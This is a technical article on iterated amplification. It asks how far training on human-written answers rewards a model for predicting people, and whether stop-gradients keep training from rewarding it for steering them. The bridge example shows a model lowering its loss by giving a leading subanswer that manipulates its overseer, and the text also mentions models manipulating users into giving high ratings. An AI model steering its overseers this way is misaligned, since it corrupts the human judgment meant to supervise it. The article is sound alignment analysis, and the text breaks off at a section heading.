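# Incentives to predict humans when training on human answers in iterated amplification

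## How iterated amplification trains a model on human answers

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI model on questions too hard for a person to answer alone. A person answers each question with the help of several copies of the model, the model learns to reproduce the answers, and the improved model helps the person with harder questions. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the method in 2016 and 2017 under the name iterated distillation and amplification.

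A person writes the answers, so they can contain information about that person as well as about the subject. For example, someone's judgment of which of two bus networks is better depends on routes and costs, and also on what they care about or tend to overlook. A model that has to reproduce that judgment might therefore do better if it learns how people think. Alignment researchers Scott Garrabrant and Rohin Shah argued in 2021 about how much this would help, first in writing and then in a conversation that Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. The question matters in practice because a model that predicts people well may also be close to one that can manipulate them.

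### Learning from recorded answers

In supervised training, a neural network receives a question and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The training software compares these probabilities with a recorded answer, the target, and computes a penalty. This is usually the log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the target. The log loss is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, and zero for a probability of 1. The software also computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each of the network's adjustable numbers (its parameters). It then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Over many questions, the average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often each answer occurs. The loss depends only on that match, and knowledge of either the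 subject or the habits of whoever wrote the answers can improve it.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) begins with the problem of supplying training targets. A program can decide who won a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. But no single person can work out good economic policy or secure a large computer network, or even reliably judge someone else's attempt, and the results may not be known for years. For such tasks, developers often use a proxy, a short-term measure that usually tracks what they want. Optimising hard for a proxy can go badly wrong. For instance, a model that maximises users' reported satisfaction may end up manipulating users into giving high ratings. Iterated amplification instead builds the target from answers to easier questions.

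### The loop

Christiano and colleagues write H for the human, X for the model in training, and Amplify^H(X) for the composite of the two, in which H answers a question by putting subquestions to copies of X. X learns from the composite's answers in the way it would ordinarily learn from H's own. Having a person work through every training question would cost far too much, so the 2018 version adds a second network, the human predictor H', which learns to stand in for H. Four processes run side by side:

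1. The software draws a question Q from a chosen distribution of questions. H writes a subquestion Q1, and X returns an answer A1. After a fixed number k of such exchanges, H writes a final answer A. The software stores the whole transcript (Q, Q1, A1, …, Qk, Ak, A).
2. H' trains on the transcripts to predict H's decisions, which means each subquestion and the final answer.
3. The software draws more questions and runs Amplify^H'(X), with H' now in H's place. It keeps each question and its final answer.
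4. X trains by supervised learning on those pairs.

For example, one task in the 2018 paper involves a permutation σ. Here, let σ be a rule that sends each of the numbers 1 to 8 to a different number in that range. Suppose it sends 3 to 5, 5 to 1, 1 to 8, 8 to 2, 2 to 6, 6 to 4, 4 to 7 and 7 back to 3. The question Q is "What is σ⁵(3)?", meaning the number reached after five steps from 3. H uses a halving rule that splits the five steps into two, two and one. H first puts "What is σ²(3)?" to a copy of X, which should return 1, and then "What is σ²(1)?", which should return 2. The last step is a "primitive" question, which H can look up directly and always gets right. Since σ(2) is 6, H answers 6. H' learns the halving rule from transcripts like this one, whereas X receives only the question and the answer 6.

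At the start of training, X answers at random, so the composite's answers to fifth powers are useless. But H can work out squares and cubes without help, such as σ²(3) from two lookups, and X soon learns to copy these answers. Once X gives reliable squares and cubes, the composite can handle powers from 4 to 7. X learns those, the composite can then handle powers from 8 to 15, and so on up to 63. At every stage the composite is slightly more accurate than X alone, so X can still learn from it. Errors accumulate from level to level, since a correct answer at one level needs several correct answers from the level below.

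H' only predicts H, but X keeps changing during training, so H' has to predict how H would respond to kinds of subanswers that did not exist earlier, and H has to keep supplying new transcripts. The copies of X that answer subquestions use a moving average of X's recent parameters, which Christiano and colleagues found made training more stable. X is trained on questions and final answers, so it never has to imitate H's decomposition and may reach the answers by a completely different route. Anything X learns about H has to come through those answers.

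If the process works, X approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H. The idealised form of that team is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies in the same way. Nobody could run HCH, but it defines what ideal training would reproduce.

### What the human has to do

H splits a question into subquestions and combines the answers. Neither step has to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies of X coordinated by H do only 10% better than one copy alone, their answers are still worth learning from. H also doesn't need to see all of the material. H could break a question about a hundred-page design document into questions about its parts, and continue until each question depends on a single isolated fact.

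H also has to judge, partly by checking the subanswers it gets from X. In one of the 2018 tasks, finding the distance between two points in a network, X gives H a candidate for the first point on the route. H looks up whether that point is next to the start and returns a question mark if it is not. A person would have to make similar checks by impression, on subanswers that no lookup can confirm. Garrabrant said in the 2021 conversation that the method also requires some oversight from the human, whatever the task, and he thought that this oversight brings in much of the richness of being human even when the task itself does not.

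Other judgements are about value. Christiano and colleagues work through a comparison of two designs for a public transit system, which H splits into how useful each design is, what each would cost, and what might go wrong. Cost splits further into construction, maintenance, non-financial costs such as disruption, and how to trade immediate costs against distant ones. Their outline for that last part includes "Evaluate our intrinsic time preferences", which is a question about people. They say that putting the pieces together takes value judgements, and they hope X will learn those judgements along with the skill. The scheme has no outside measure of a good answer, and H's way of combining the parts implicitly sets the standard, so X is meant to learn something about H.

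Christiano and colleagues nevertheless present the method as a way to avoid one kind of human modelling. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older approach, infers what people want from what they do. For tasks beyond human ability, it would need an accurate model of human thinking, which its designers do not know how to specify. Iterated amplification does not require designers to specify such a model, but training might still produce one inside X if doing so lowered the loss.

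### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five algorithmic puzzles. A hard-coded program played the part of H.

| Task | What X has to answer | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an element ends up after up to 63 steps | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of one variable in a chain of definitions | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |
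| Union find | The label shared by everything connected to a given point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a directed graph | 24,000 |

Each puzzle started at size 8 and grew towards size 64 whenever X predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly. For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of network directly on correct answers computed by a program. Iterated amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown. It also took about twice the computation per question, because producing the targets required running X and H' several times for each question.

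Ordinary supervised learning would require an outside expert to provide tens of millions of labelled examples. Amplification would require what the paper calls tens of thousands of examples of decomposition, and fewer than 10,000 for two of the tasks. X itself did not learn from less data, since it needed somewhat more training steps than the ordinary network, but H' wrote its labels. H' could learn to split puzzles quickly because splitting a puzzle by a fixed rule is much easier than solving it.

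That advantage could shrink with real people. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more examples, and they suggest that predicting H might require a high-quality language model. They say their experiments provide no evidence on whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, or whether a network could learn the messy decompositions people would produce.

The experiments also don't show what X would learn about a person. The program that played H had no opinions and no habits beyond its few rules, and the answers followed from the puzzle, so knowing about human beings could not have helped X. The questions were also narrow. In general, the training distribution has to cover every subquestion that comes up as well as the questions of real interest. For the puzzles, the subquestions were more puzzles of the same sort. For the transit comparison, they would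 range from interest rates to the social effects of construction work, and the target each time would be a person's answer or a prediction of one.

### Use and study in 2025 and 2026

The name "iterated distillation and amplification" is also used for training without human answers. Deep Cogito, a company in San Francisco, announced in *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) that it had used the method to train open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, and in *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) it extended the approach to 671 billion. Its amplification step uses extra computation, such as longer reasoning or several attempts at an answer, which the model then learns to do without. No person writes answers in the loop. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, a June 2026 paper, studied a related loop in which a program checks every solution; the model improved from round to round, but the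 gains did not accelerate. The version with a human remains mostly a proposal, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists it among techniques that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks. Decomposition alone has been studied more, with mixed results. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped on factual and reading-comprehension questions but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks captured what a conversation was about but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Which tasks can be split usefully is still an open problem.

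### The debate of 2019 to 2021

The early 2019 post *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that studies AI alignment), urged caution about designs for advanced AI that rely on models of people. They included iterated distillation and amplification among the approaches whose basic setup involves human modelling. But they said some of its technical results might carry over to a setup in which an algorithm supplies the feedback, as one did in the 2018 puzzles.

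Two years later, the post ranked low in a vote on the best writing of 2019 on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears. One of Garrabrant's colleagues lamented this in the comments under the results, *2019 Review*, and Shah, who worked at DeepMind, replied that most of the post's arguments did not convince him. By early February 2021, he and Garrabrant were discussing iterated amplification. They continued the discussion in a spoken conversation on 28 February, which Eli Tyre of the Center for Applied Rationality facilitated, and Bensinger posted the edited transcript on 4 August.

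In the February comments, Garrabrant granted that iterated amplification, done right, might not reward a model for manipulating the human, but he argued that it at least provides "an incentive to predict the human on a wide range of inputs". Shah replied that the strength of this incentive varies, mainly with the task and how one structures the reasoning. They disagreed about how much learning to predict people in general would help a model trained on human-written answers.

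## What counts as an incentive to predict people in general

Part of this disagreement came from the word "incentive". In the 2021 conversation, Shah said that on a very broad definition there is always an incentive to model humans, because an AI system needs some information about people's preferences to do anything they would like. Garrabrant found the word distracting and said he cared about whether the system models humans at all.

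Here, an incentive is how much a model's training loss falls when the model acquires or uses some knowledge. It can be large, small or zero, depending on the training method. It is tied to the gradient because the small changes in loss at each training step add up to the total fall. But gradient descent may miss knowledge that would lower the loss, for instance if a model has to learn several things together before any of them helps. The definition doesn't imply that the model wants to predict anyone.

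*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses "incentive" differently, for agents that choose actions. Response incentives concern which changes in the environment affect an agent's best decision, and instrumental control incentives concern whether the agent can influence its utility (its score) through some variable. The paper's closest concept to the one needed here is the value of information, which is how much better an agent can do if it observes something before it decides.

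### Four things a model can learn from human answers

Suppose a model trains on answers that a person wrote, and one of the questions is "What is 47 + 38?" The model could learn about the subject, such as that the sum is 85. It could also learn the procedure the person follows. If people are instructed to round every sum down to the nearest ten, the target is 80, and the model has to learn that rule to predict it.

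The model could also pick up a step of human thinking and run it for itself. Many people turn 47 + 38 into 50 + 38 − 3, and a network could learn to add that way too. Finally, it could learn about the person as an object to be predicted. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 writes 75, and a model could give 75 some probability even though its own calculation gives 85. (A model that answered every question by predicting a person would follow what Christiano calls the instrumental policy.)

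The debate about human modelling concerns predicting a person as an object. Knowledge of the subject and the procedure is easy to exclude, but human ways of thinking that the model uses itself are harder to classify. Rounding 47 up to 50 works in a network for the same reason that it works in someone's head, so a model can use the trick without representing a person. Shah allowed for this in the February comments. He expected a system trained to design better transistors to learn mainly about transistors, or possibly about how to think about transistors as humans do. In the conversation, Garrabrant described a related possibility, that people might have access to a "core" of how to make decisions that isn't specific to humans but that nobody can write down as code. X could then learn this core from H's answers without learning much about H.

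But a network that copies a step people use can also copy the mistakes they make in it. A network could give 75 a probability of 4% by working out 85 and separately storing the fact that people forget carries. It could also run two versions of human addition, one with the carry and one without, and mix the results. Both methods give the same loss, and repeating the process that produces a mistake is often the simplest way to predict it. A measure based on loss therefore counts what a model gains from knowing how people go wrong, in either form. The two forms would differ on other questions, such as how someone compares two bus networks, where a representation of people as hasty might help but adding without carries would not.

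### Deriving the measure

Q is the question and A is the person's answer. T is everything that the subject matter and the prescribed procedure contribute, and Z is the set of features of the human, such as habits, opinions and blind spots. A model's average log loss is lowest when its probabilities match the true ones, written P below.

A model that makes full use of Q and T, but has learned nothing about Z, can therefore do no better on average than

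L(A | Q, T) = E[−ln P(A | Q, T)],

where E means the average over training questions and answers. A model that also makes full use of Z can reach

L(A | Q, T, Z) = E[−ln P(A | Q, T, Z)].

The incentive to learn Z is the difference between them:

L(A | Q, T) − L(A | Q, T, Z) = E[ln (P(A | Q, T, Z) / P(A | Q, T))] = I(A; Z | Q, T).

The last expression is the conditional mutual information between the answer and the human features, given the question, the subject and the procedure. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when Z makes no difference to the answer once Q and T are fixed.

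Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, proved a more general result that supports this choice of measure. They considered every possible penalty for wrong predictions and defined the benefit of extra information as the amount it reduces the expected penalty. They required that merging outcomes that reveal the same thing about the extra information not increase this benefit. With three or more possible outcomes, the benefit must then be the mutual information, up to a constant factor, and log loss is the penalty that produces it. If some information is already available, the benefit is the conditional mutual information, as above. With only two outcomes, other measures also meet the requirement.

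The formula applies to both networks in the 2018 scheme, but the results can differ. X writes an answer symbol by symbol, and the losses on the symbols add up to the log loss on the whole answer. H' predicts every subquestion as well as the final answer, so more of its targets can reflect H's habits. In the permutation puzzle, H splits five steps into two, two and one. Suppose the instructions let H put the single step first, in the middle or last, and H always puts it last. If H' assigned equal probability to all three orders, learning H's preference would lower its log loss by ln 3, or about 1.10, on each such question. Learning the preference wouldn't lower X's loss, because every order leads to the same answer. X also learns from answers that H' produced, so a habit that H' doesn't learn can't reach X through those answers.

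### An example with dropped carries

Suppose a model trains on sums that all involve a carry and have 101 possible answers, from 0 to 100. People give the right answer 95% of the time and drop the carry 4% of the time. The remaining 1% of their answers are spread evenly over the other 99 numbers. The losses below use natural logarithms, so they are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| What the model has learned | Probability given to 85 | Probability given to 75 | Probability given to each other answer | Average loss |
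|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 4.615 |
| Addition, and how often people are wrong | 0.95 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.429 |
| Also that people drop carries | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 0.269 |

Learning arithmetic reduces the loss by about 4.19 nats per question compared with guessing, and learning about dropped carries reduces it by about 0.16 more. The remaining 0.27 nats come from chance, since no model in the example can predict when a person will slip or which stray number they will write.

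Mutual information is zero when Z is certain, and in this example people's habit never changes. The calculation therefore treats Z as the wrong answer that people favour on a given sum, with all 100 wrong answers equally likely beforehand. Without Z, each has probability 0.05/100, as in the second row of the table. Learning the habit therefore lowers a model's loss by 0.16 per question, compared with a model that never learns it.

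The baseline also includes the fact that people are wrong 5% of the time. A model that could add but assumed people were right 99% of the time would have a loss 0.04 nats higher. Counting this fact about people as part of Z instead would make the incentive a little larger.

The saving equals the error rate multiplied by a number, here about 3.19, that depends on how unevenly the errors are spread over the wrong answers. If people made a tenth as many errors with the same split between dropped carries and other mistakes, the saving would drop to about 0.016 nats. If their errors were spread evenly over all the wrong answers, the saving would be zero at any error rate. Carelessness therefore creates an incentive to model people only if the errors follow a pattern.

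The habit accounts for under 4% of what the model can learn, and arithmetic accounts for the rest. Once the model can add, any further improvement has to come from learning the habit. A small incentive can therefore matter late in training, if training lasts long enough and the network has spare capacity.

### Narrow and general knowledge of people

A model that has learned that people sometimes forget to carry can use this to predict their answers, but only on sums. Predicting people in general means using a shared model of how they think across many kinds of question. A shared model improves predictions when, for many kinds of question, the same trait explains the parts of people's answers that Q and T don't determine.

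One can compare narrow and general knowledge by their average saving per training question. If type i makes up a share w_i of the training questions and a piece of knowledge saves g_i nats on each, its average saving is the sum of w_i × g_i over all types. The table below compares the carry habit with a broader trait, a tendency to skip steps when hurried. All the numbers except the 0.16 are invented for illustration.

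| Type of question | Share of training | Saving from the carry habit | Saving from the hurry trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 10% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Estimates of cost | 40% | 0 | 0.04 |
| Comparisons of designs | 50% | 0 | 0.03 |
| Weighted average | | 0.016 | 0.036 |

Learning the hurry trait saves less than a third as much on sums as learning that people drop carries, but more than twice as much overall. The two savings wouldn't add up if a model learned both, because hurry partly explains why people drop carries.

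A general model of people has an advantage over a separate rule for each type of question only because learning rules takes data and storing them takes capacity. A network with unlimited data and capacity could do just as well with the separate rules.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines epiplexity as the information in the model that gives the shortest description of a data set, for an observer with limited computing power. Random content such as the stray 1% of answers doesn't count, since a model can't do better by storing anything about it. A pattern belongs in the model if it shortens the encoding of the whole data set by more than it lengthens the model. The carry habit saves about 1,590 nats over 10,000 sums, so it would belong in the model even if the rule for it were fairly long.

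The same reasoning shows when a model of a shared trait has a shorter description than separate rules. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each separate rule takes 200 nats to describe, a general model of hurried people takes 1,000, and applying that model to each type of question takes another 50. The separate rules are shorter for six types of question, at 1,200 nats against 1,300, but the general model is shorter for seven, at 1,350 against 1,400. The general model would also help the network predict answers to a new type of question before it had seen enough of them to form a separate rule. Gradient descent doesn't calculate description lengths, so this is only a rough guide to what a network would learn.

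Garrabrant's claim about predicting the human on a wide range of inputs therefore also requires H's traits to carry over from one kind of question to another. A wide range gives a shared model many chances to help, but if H had an unrelated quirk in every domain, X would do best with a long list of quirks. If H strictly followed a procedure, Q and T would determine every answer, and the incentive would be zero on every type of question. Garrabrant excluded this case, saying that predicting people who follow a "non-humanlike algorithm" very strictly doesn't count as predicting them in general. But he thought a lot would have to go right for people to answer real questions that way. Shah's spectrum is mainly about how much of people's answers to real tasks is left for a shared trait to explain.

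### What to count as background

In the discussion after the 2021 conversation, Donald Hobson objected that mutual information with humans is too weak a criterion for saying that a system models them. He suggested something closer to mutual information conditional on physics and other background facts about the universe.

The addition example shows why he was right. A full description of how someone answers sums includes the fact that they can add. If Z were that description and the measure left out T, the measure would attribute all 4.35 nats to the human features, although nearly all of that is arithmetic. Conditioning on T reduces the amount to 0.16 nats.

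The post *failures of throttling logical information* works through an example of the opposite mistake. It considers an overseer that stops an AI agent from running any calculation that would reveal too much about humans. This is difficult because so many calculations are useful for predicting people. Finding a way to invert matrices, for example, might help to predict almost anything, so the overseer might have to forbid it. Conditioning on T would solve this part of the problem, since matrix inversion is background. But it wouldn't solve a deeper problem that the post also identifies, which is that searching for a plan people would approve of necessarily produces information about what they approve of. In iterated amplification, some of Z is likewise information that X is supposed to learn, such as how H weighs immediate downsides against distant ones.

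One can also condition on too much. Suppose T included all of physics and the exact state of H's brain. Then T would fix H's answer, apart from any true randomness, and Z would add nothing, so the measure would be zero even for a system that predicted H by simulating H in full. T therefore has to leave out facts about the particular person and about people in general, except where the question itself is about people. If the question is how voters will respond to a tax, a model has to learn human psychology even if H contributes nothing of their own. The measure would then show a small incentive to learn about H but would not include the large incentive to learn about voters, so one has to report both for such tasks.

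### "Logical mutual information"

Garrabrant replied to Hobson that he hadn't meant mutual information as the final test. He thought the right concept might be something like "logical mutual information", which he said nobody had invented yet. He wanted to use it to check whether a trained system contains a model of humans. He compared this to credit scoring, where developers can test whether the last layer of a network reveals an applicant's race and then train the network so that it doesn't.

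Ordinary mutual information is awkward for that purpose because it describes quantities that vary together, and a trained network is a fixed program, as is any particular calculation inside it. If nothing varies, the mutual information is zero, even when one program contains a copy of the other. Hobson thought ordinary mutual information would be good enough, because a good deal of quantum randomness went into human psychology. Garrabrant answered that it is intractable, and that finding a computable replacement would take more than saying "computable approximations".

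*Speculations on information under logical uncertainty* (TsviBT, 2016) had earlier tried to define information between calculations. The proposal starts with a predictor that can give probabilities to the results of calculations it hasn't carried out. One calculation is informative about another if learning its result changes the predictor's probabilities for the other. For example, take two hard, unrelated calculations that each produce 0 or 1, and a third that produces 1 if their results differ. If the first two results look like coin flips, learning one of them gives no ordinary information about the third. But a predictor with limited time that learns the first result could spend the time it saves on the second calculation and end up more confident about the third, which TsviBT counts as real information.

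TsviBT acknowledges problems with the proposal and concluded that it doesn't work as stated. The result depends on which predictor one chooses. If the predictor is strong enough to work out the second calculation directly, nothing else is informative about it, because the predictor has no uncertainty left to reduce. A predictor given a larger store of known results also needs more time to read them, and with that time it may solve the calculation anyway.

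This leaves Garrabrant's test for human models inside a network undefined. The incentive can be measured without that definition because it depends on how a network's average loss changes over real training questions, which vary even if H and the network stay fixed. But this measure describes what the training data reward, and a network could still have acquired a model of people in some other way.

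### Models with limited capacity

The formula I(A; Z | Q, T) assumes that a model can make perfect use of whatever it has learned, which real networks can't do. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, adapt mutual information to account for this limit. They choose a family of models, V, and find the lowest average log loss that any member can reach, first without some piece of information and then with it. The difference is the predictive V-information. If V contains every possible model, predictive V-information equals ordinary mutual information.

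The paper's opening example is a set of intercepted messages in code. Unlimited computation could decode them, so in principle they reveal the enemy's plans, but they are almost useless to anyone who can't break the code. Decoding them creates usable information, although it adds no information in the ordinary sense.

The incentive to learn about people can therefore be smaller for a limited model than the formula suggests. Suppose a network can add columns of digits but can't carry, so it can compute 75 but not 85. If it learns that people omit the carry 4% of the time, its average loss falls from 4.615 to 4.589. That is a reduction of less than 0.03 nats, compared with 0.16 for a better network. Learning this habit reduces the loss substantially only if the network is already reasonably good at the subject.

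The incentive can also be larger than the formula suggests. Suppose H is an engineer who always finds the right cause of a fault, and who writes "Is the pump broken?" only after coming to suspect the pump. Knowing H's habits doesn't help a model that can work out the cause itself, and the formula gives zero. A weaker model that can't diagnose the fault could still learn that the answer to such questions from H is usually yes. So a model may benefit from knowing about H because the subject is too hard for it, and that benefit would shrink as it got better at engineering. This could happen in iterated amplification, because X answers subquestions that H wrote.

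Networks with limited computing power would also have to describe people in a simplified way. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules for switching the cells of a grid on and off produce patterns that move and interact. An observer with unlimited computing power could run the rules, but a limited one does better by learning the kinds of pattern and how they behave. Present networks couldn't simulate H's brain cell by cell, so if one learned to predict H at all, it would presumably use something like traits.

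Different kinds of knowledge also compete for X's capacity. Christiano and colleagues note that the distribution of training questions determines how X allocates that capacity, and that designers therefore have to choose it carefully. A small network might leave out a trait that saves 0.036 nats on average in favor of facts about the subject that save more, while a larger network might have room for both.

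A researcher could also use V-information to measure the incentive in practice, by training two networks of the same kind on the same answers and giving only one of them a description of the person who wrote each answer. The gap between their losses on new answers estimates how much that kind of network gains from the description. To test for generality, the researcher could base the description on one type of question and measure the gap on another. Xu and colleagues prove that estimates of V-information become reliable as the number of examples grows, provided the family of models isn't too complex. The estimate only covers features that the description includes, so a gap near zero could also mean that the description was poor.

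### Incentives that training never invokes

In the February comments, Shah and Garrabrant discussed the 2018 puzzles, in which a fixed program played H. Garrabrant agreed that training didn't push X to manipulate the program, but he still felt there was "some weird counterfactual incentive" to do so. He couldn't say what this meant, and he agreed that it made no difference to what happened. Shah answered that such incentives arise in any situation and don't matter in practice because training never invokes them.

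The same distinction applies to predicting people. Suppose H judges designs more harshly late at night but writes every training answer in the morning. Knowing how H judges at night would help on questions that never come up in training, so those questions have a weight w_i of zero and add nothing to the incentive. Shah didn't think any approach could make thinking about humans completely useless, since a system could probably learn something useful from the fact that humans decided to build it. That knowledge might help a little on real training questions, so the incentive would be positive but perhaps tiny. This is one reason he preferred to think of a spectrum.

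Shah's point is strongest for knowledge that is useful only outside training and weaker for general traits. For example, X could learn from morning answers that H becomes harsher as H gets tired, which could also help predict H at night. Finzi and colleagues argue that structures a network learns from one kind of data can be reused on another, though they say epiplexity doesn't guarantee this. Also, as X improves during training, H sees new kinds of subanswer and may ask new kinds of subquestion, so a habit that made no difference early can start to matter later.

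## Why training rewards predicting the human but not steering the human

X learns from H's answers, but it also influences them because H reads its subanswers. X could therefore lower its loss by predicting H better or by giving subanswers that make H easier to predict. Garrabrant argued in the February comments that iterated amplification rewards better predictions and mostly doesn't reward steering H.

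### Garrabrant's argument

The argument concerns the equation X = Amplify^H(X). A model that satisfies it is a fixed point of training, because it already gives the answers that H would give with its help. X appears on both sides. On the left, it answers a question alone. On the right, it supplies the subanswers that H reads. In steps, the argument runs:

1. A process that optimises directly for a fixed point can adjust X on both sides. It has an incentive to manipulate H, since a change in H's answer can bring the two sides together just as well as a change in X's answer.
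2. Iterated amplification passes gradients only through the X on the left. It treats H's answer as a constant (a stop-gradient), so X gets no credit for having influenced that answer.
3. X still gets credit for matching H's answers, which gives it an incentive to predict H on a wide range of inputs.
4. That incentive disappears if the answers carry no information about H. This could happen if H can imitate some non-human process, and thinking about people doesn't help with that process.

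Garrabrant said only that he could imagine arguing for the claim about steering. He suspected that over many iterations some optimisation might still pass through the X on the right, though perhaps much less. He also said he was confused about how optimising towards a moving target differs from looking for a fixed point. He thought that learning to predict people is close to learning to manipulate them, but that claim is about skills, not about what training rewards.

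Shah asked what would change if a person replaced the program in the 2018 puzzles and gave exactly the same answers. Garrabrant agreed that nothing would, unless the model could detect that it was dealing with a person and then ignored its training signal. The gradient depends on the answers, so it matters that H is human only to the extent that this affects them.

### A leading subanswer

Suppose H has to decide whether a town should replace a bridge, and asks X about the bridge's condition. X could give a plain subanswer that lists the cracks and the inspection dates, or a leading one that lists the same cracks and dwells on a bridge that collapsed elsewhere. X also has to predict H's answer to the main question.

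| Subanswer | H answers yes | H answers no | Lowest average loss X can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 40% | 0.67 nats |
| Leading | 95% | 5% | 0.20 nats |

The lowest possible loss is the uncertainty left in H's answer, which for the plain subanswer is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.67 nats. If gradients passed through X on both sides, training would favor the leading subanswer because its lowest possible loss is about 0.47 nats per question below the plain subanswer's.

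X would get that credit gradually, as more of its subanswers became leading. Let λ be the share of X's subanswers that are leading, so that H says yes with probability p = 0.6 + 0.35λ. If X always predicts p correctly, its loss changes with λ at a rate of −0.35 ln(p/(1 − p)). This rate is −0.14 when X never leads H and −1.03 when X always does, and integrating it from λ = 0 to λ = 1 gives the fall of 0.47. A stop-gradient sets the rate to zero for every λ, because it treats p as a constant. X still learns to predict 60% when its subanswers are plain and 95% when they are leading, but training gives it no credit for raising H's probability of saying yes.

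Training on the subquestion also penalizes leading answers, because X is trained to predict what H would say about the bridge's condition. If H would always describe it plainly, a model that leads with probability λ has an average loss of −ln(1 − λ) on the subquestion. With a stop-gradient, this is the only pressure on λ. With a full gradient, the two effects compete, and with these numbers leading H would lower the total loss only if at least five main questions, each as common in training as the subquestion, depended on the same subanswer. A full gradient would therefore reward steering most on subquestions that come up in many main questions.

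In the 2018 software, X trained on stored answers, so no gradient could reach the copies of X that had supplied the subanswers, and the software didn't need a special operation to stop it. Nobody can compute a gradient through a person, but a designer could estimate one by trying out different subanswers and reinforcing those that preceded low losses. A designer could also pass a gradient through H', which is a network.

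Abram Demski's post *Partial Agency* treats this as one case of a more general phenomenon, which Evan Hubinger had called "myopia" and Garrabrant "stop-gradients". Demski compares it to a Nash equilibrium. A player's strategy affects their payoff directly, and also indirectly, because the other players know the strategy and respond to it. In equilibrium, each player chooses the best strategy given what the others do, ignoring the indirect effect. X is in a similar position if we treat H's answer as the other players' response.

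### Stable predictions and optimal predictions

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) mathematically analyzes predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if no other model has lower loss on the outcomes it brings about, with those outcomes held fixed. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the outcomes that model itself would bring about.

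Their simplest example is a biased coin. On one kind of toss, it comes up heads with probability ½ + μ + εθ, where the model's prediction is ½ + θ and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. On the other kind, the signs reverse. The loss is the squared error. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, and start with θ = 0.2. Retraining on the results gives θ = 0.22, then 0.222, and settles at μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.222. This stable model correctly predicts a 72.2% chance of heads. The value that minimizes the average loss is μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25. That model predicts 75% although the coin comes up heads only 72.5% of the time, and its average loss is slightly lower, at 0.2000 against 0.2006. Exaggerating lowers the loss because it makes the coin more lopsided and hence easier to predict.

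Retraining on the latest outcomes corresponds to the stop-gradient in iterated amplification. If the retraining settles, it produces a stable model, which training does not reward for exaggerating. The stable model still influences the coin, which would come up heads 70% of the time if θ were zero. Similarly, X could end up with a large influence on H, even though training never rewarded that influence.

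Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, apply this to an AI system whose forecast of a yes-or-no event can affect the event. Let f(p) be the event's true probability after a forecast of p. With a stop-gradient, the log loss pushes p towards f(p), in proportion to (f(p) − p)/(p(1 − p)), whether or not the new forecast makes the event more predictable. They prove that, for the log loss and any other score that only the true probability optimises, a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point, f(p) = p.

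Garrabrant's phrase about optimising directly for a fixed point could therefore mean two things. Following the full gradient of the log loss leads to a performatively optimal model, which often isn't a fixed point. A strict search for a fixed point would instead minimise the excess loss, which is X's loss minus the lowest loss any model could have on the same answers. In the bridge example, the excess is zero for both kinds of subanswer as long as X predicts the right percentages, so a strict search wouldn't reward the leading subanswer. It would reward steering only if X were too limited to match H's natural answers exactly and could push H towards simpler ones. Real networks are limited in this way, so the first step of the argument probably still holds, but the reward could be much smaller than 0.47 nats.

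The excess loss also helps with Garrabrant's puzzle about moving targets. *Transforming myopic optimization to ordinary optimization* describes how to turn a problem in which the optimiser ignores part of its own influence into an ordinary optimisation problem whose optima are the original problem's fixed points. Optimising towards a moving target can therefore give the same result as ordinary optimisation of an objective other than the log loss.

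None of this guarantees that training converges. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and curved enough and outcomes respond weakly enough to the model (that is, if ε is small enough). Without these conditions it can cycle. For example, if H always rejected whatever X last said, X would alternate between yes and no forever. They also prove that, under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are within a constant times ε of each other. This bound is less reassuring for amplification, where ε is large by design because H is supposed to rely on X's help. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

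The convergence theorem also assumes that the loss is strongly convex in the model's parameters, which isn't true for neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) tries to avoid this assumption by letting the outcomes depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that a stable model can be far from optimal and develops algorithms that minimise the full loss, including the model's effect on outcomes. That may be an improvement for a bank, but in iterated amplification such an algorithm would reward X for steering H.

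### Many rounds of training

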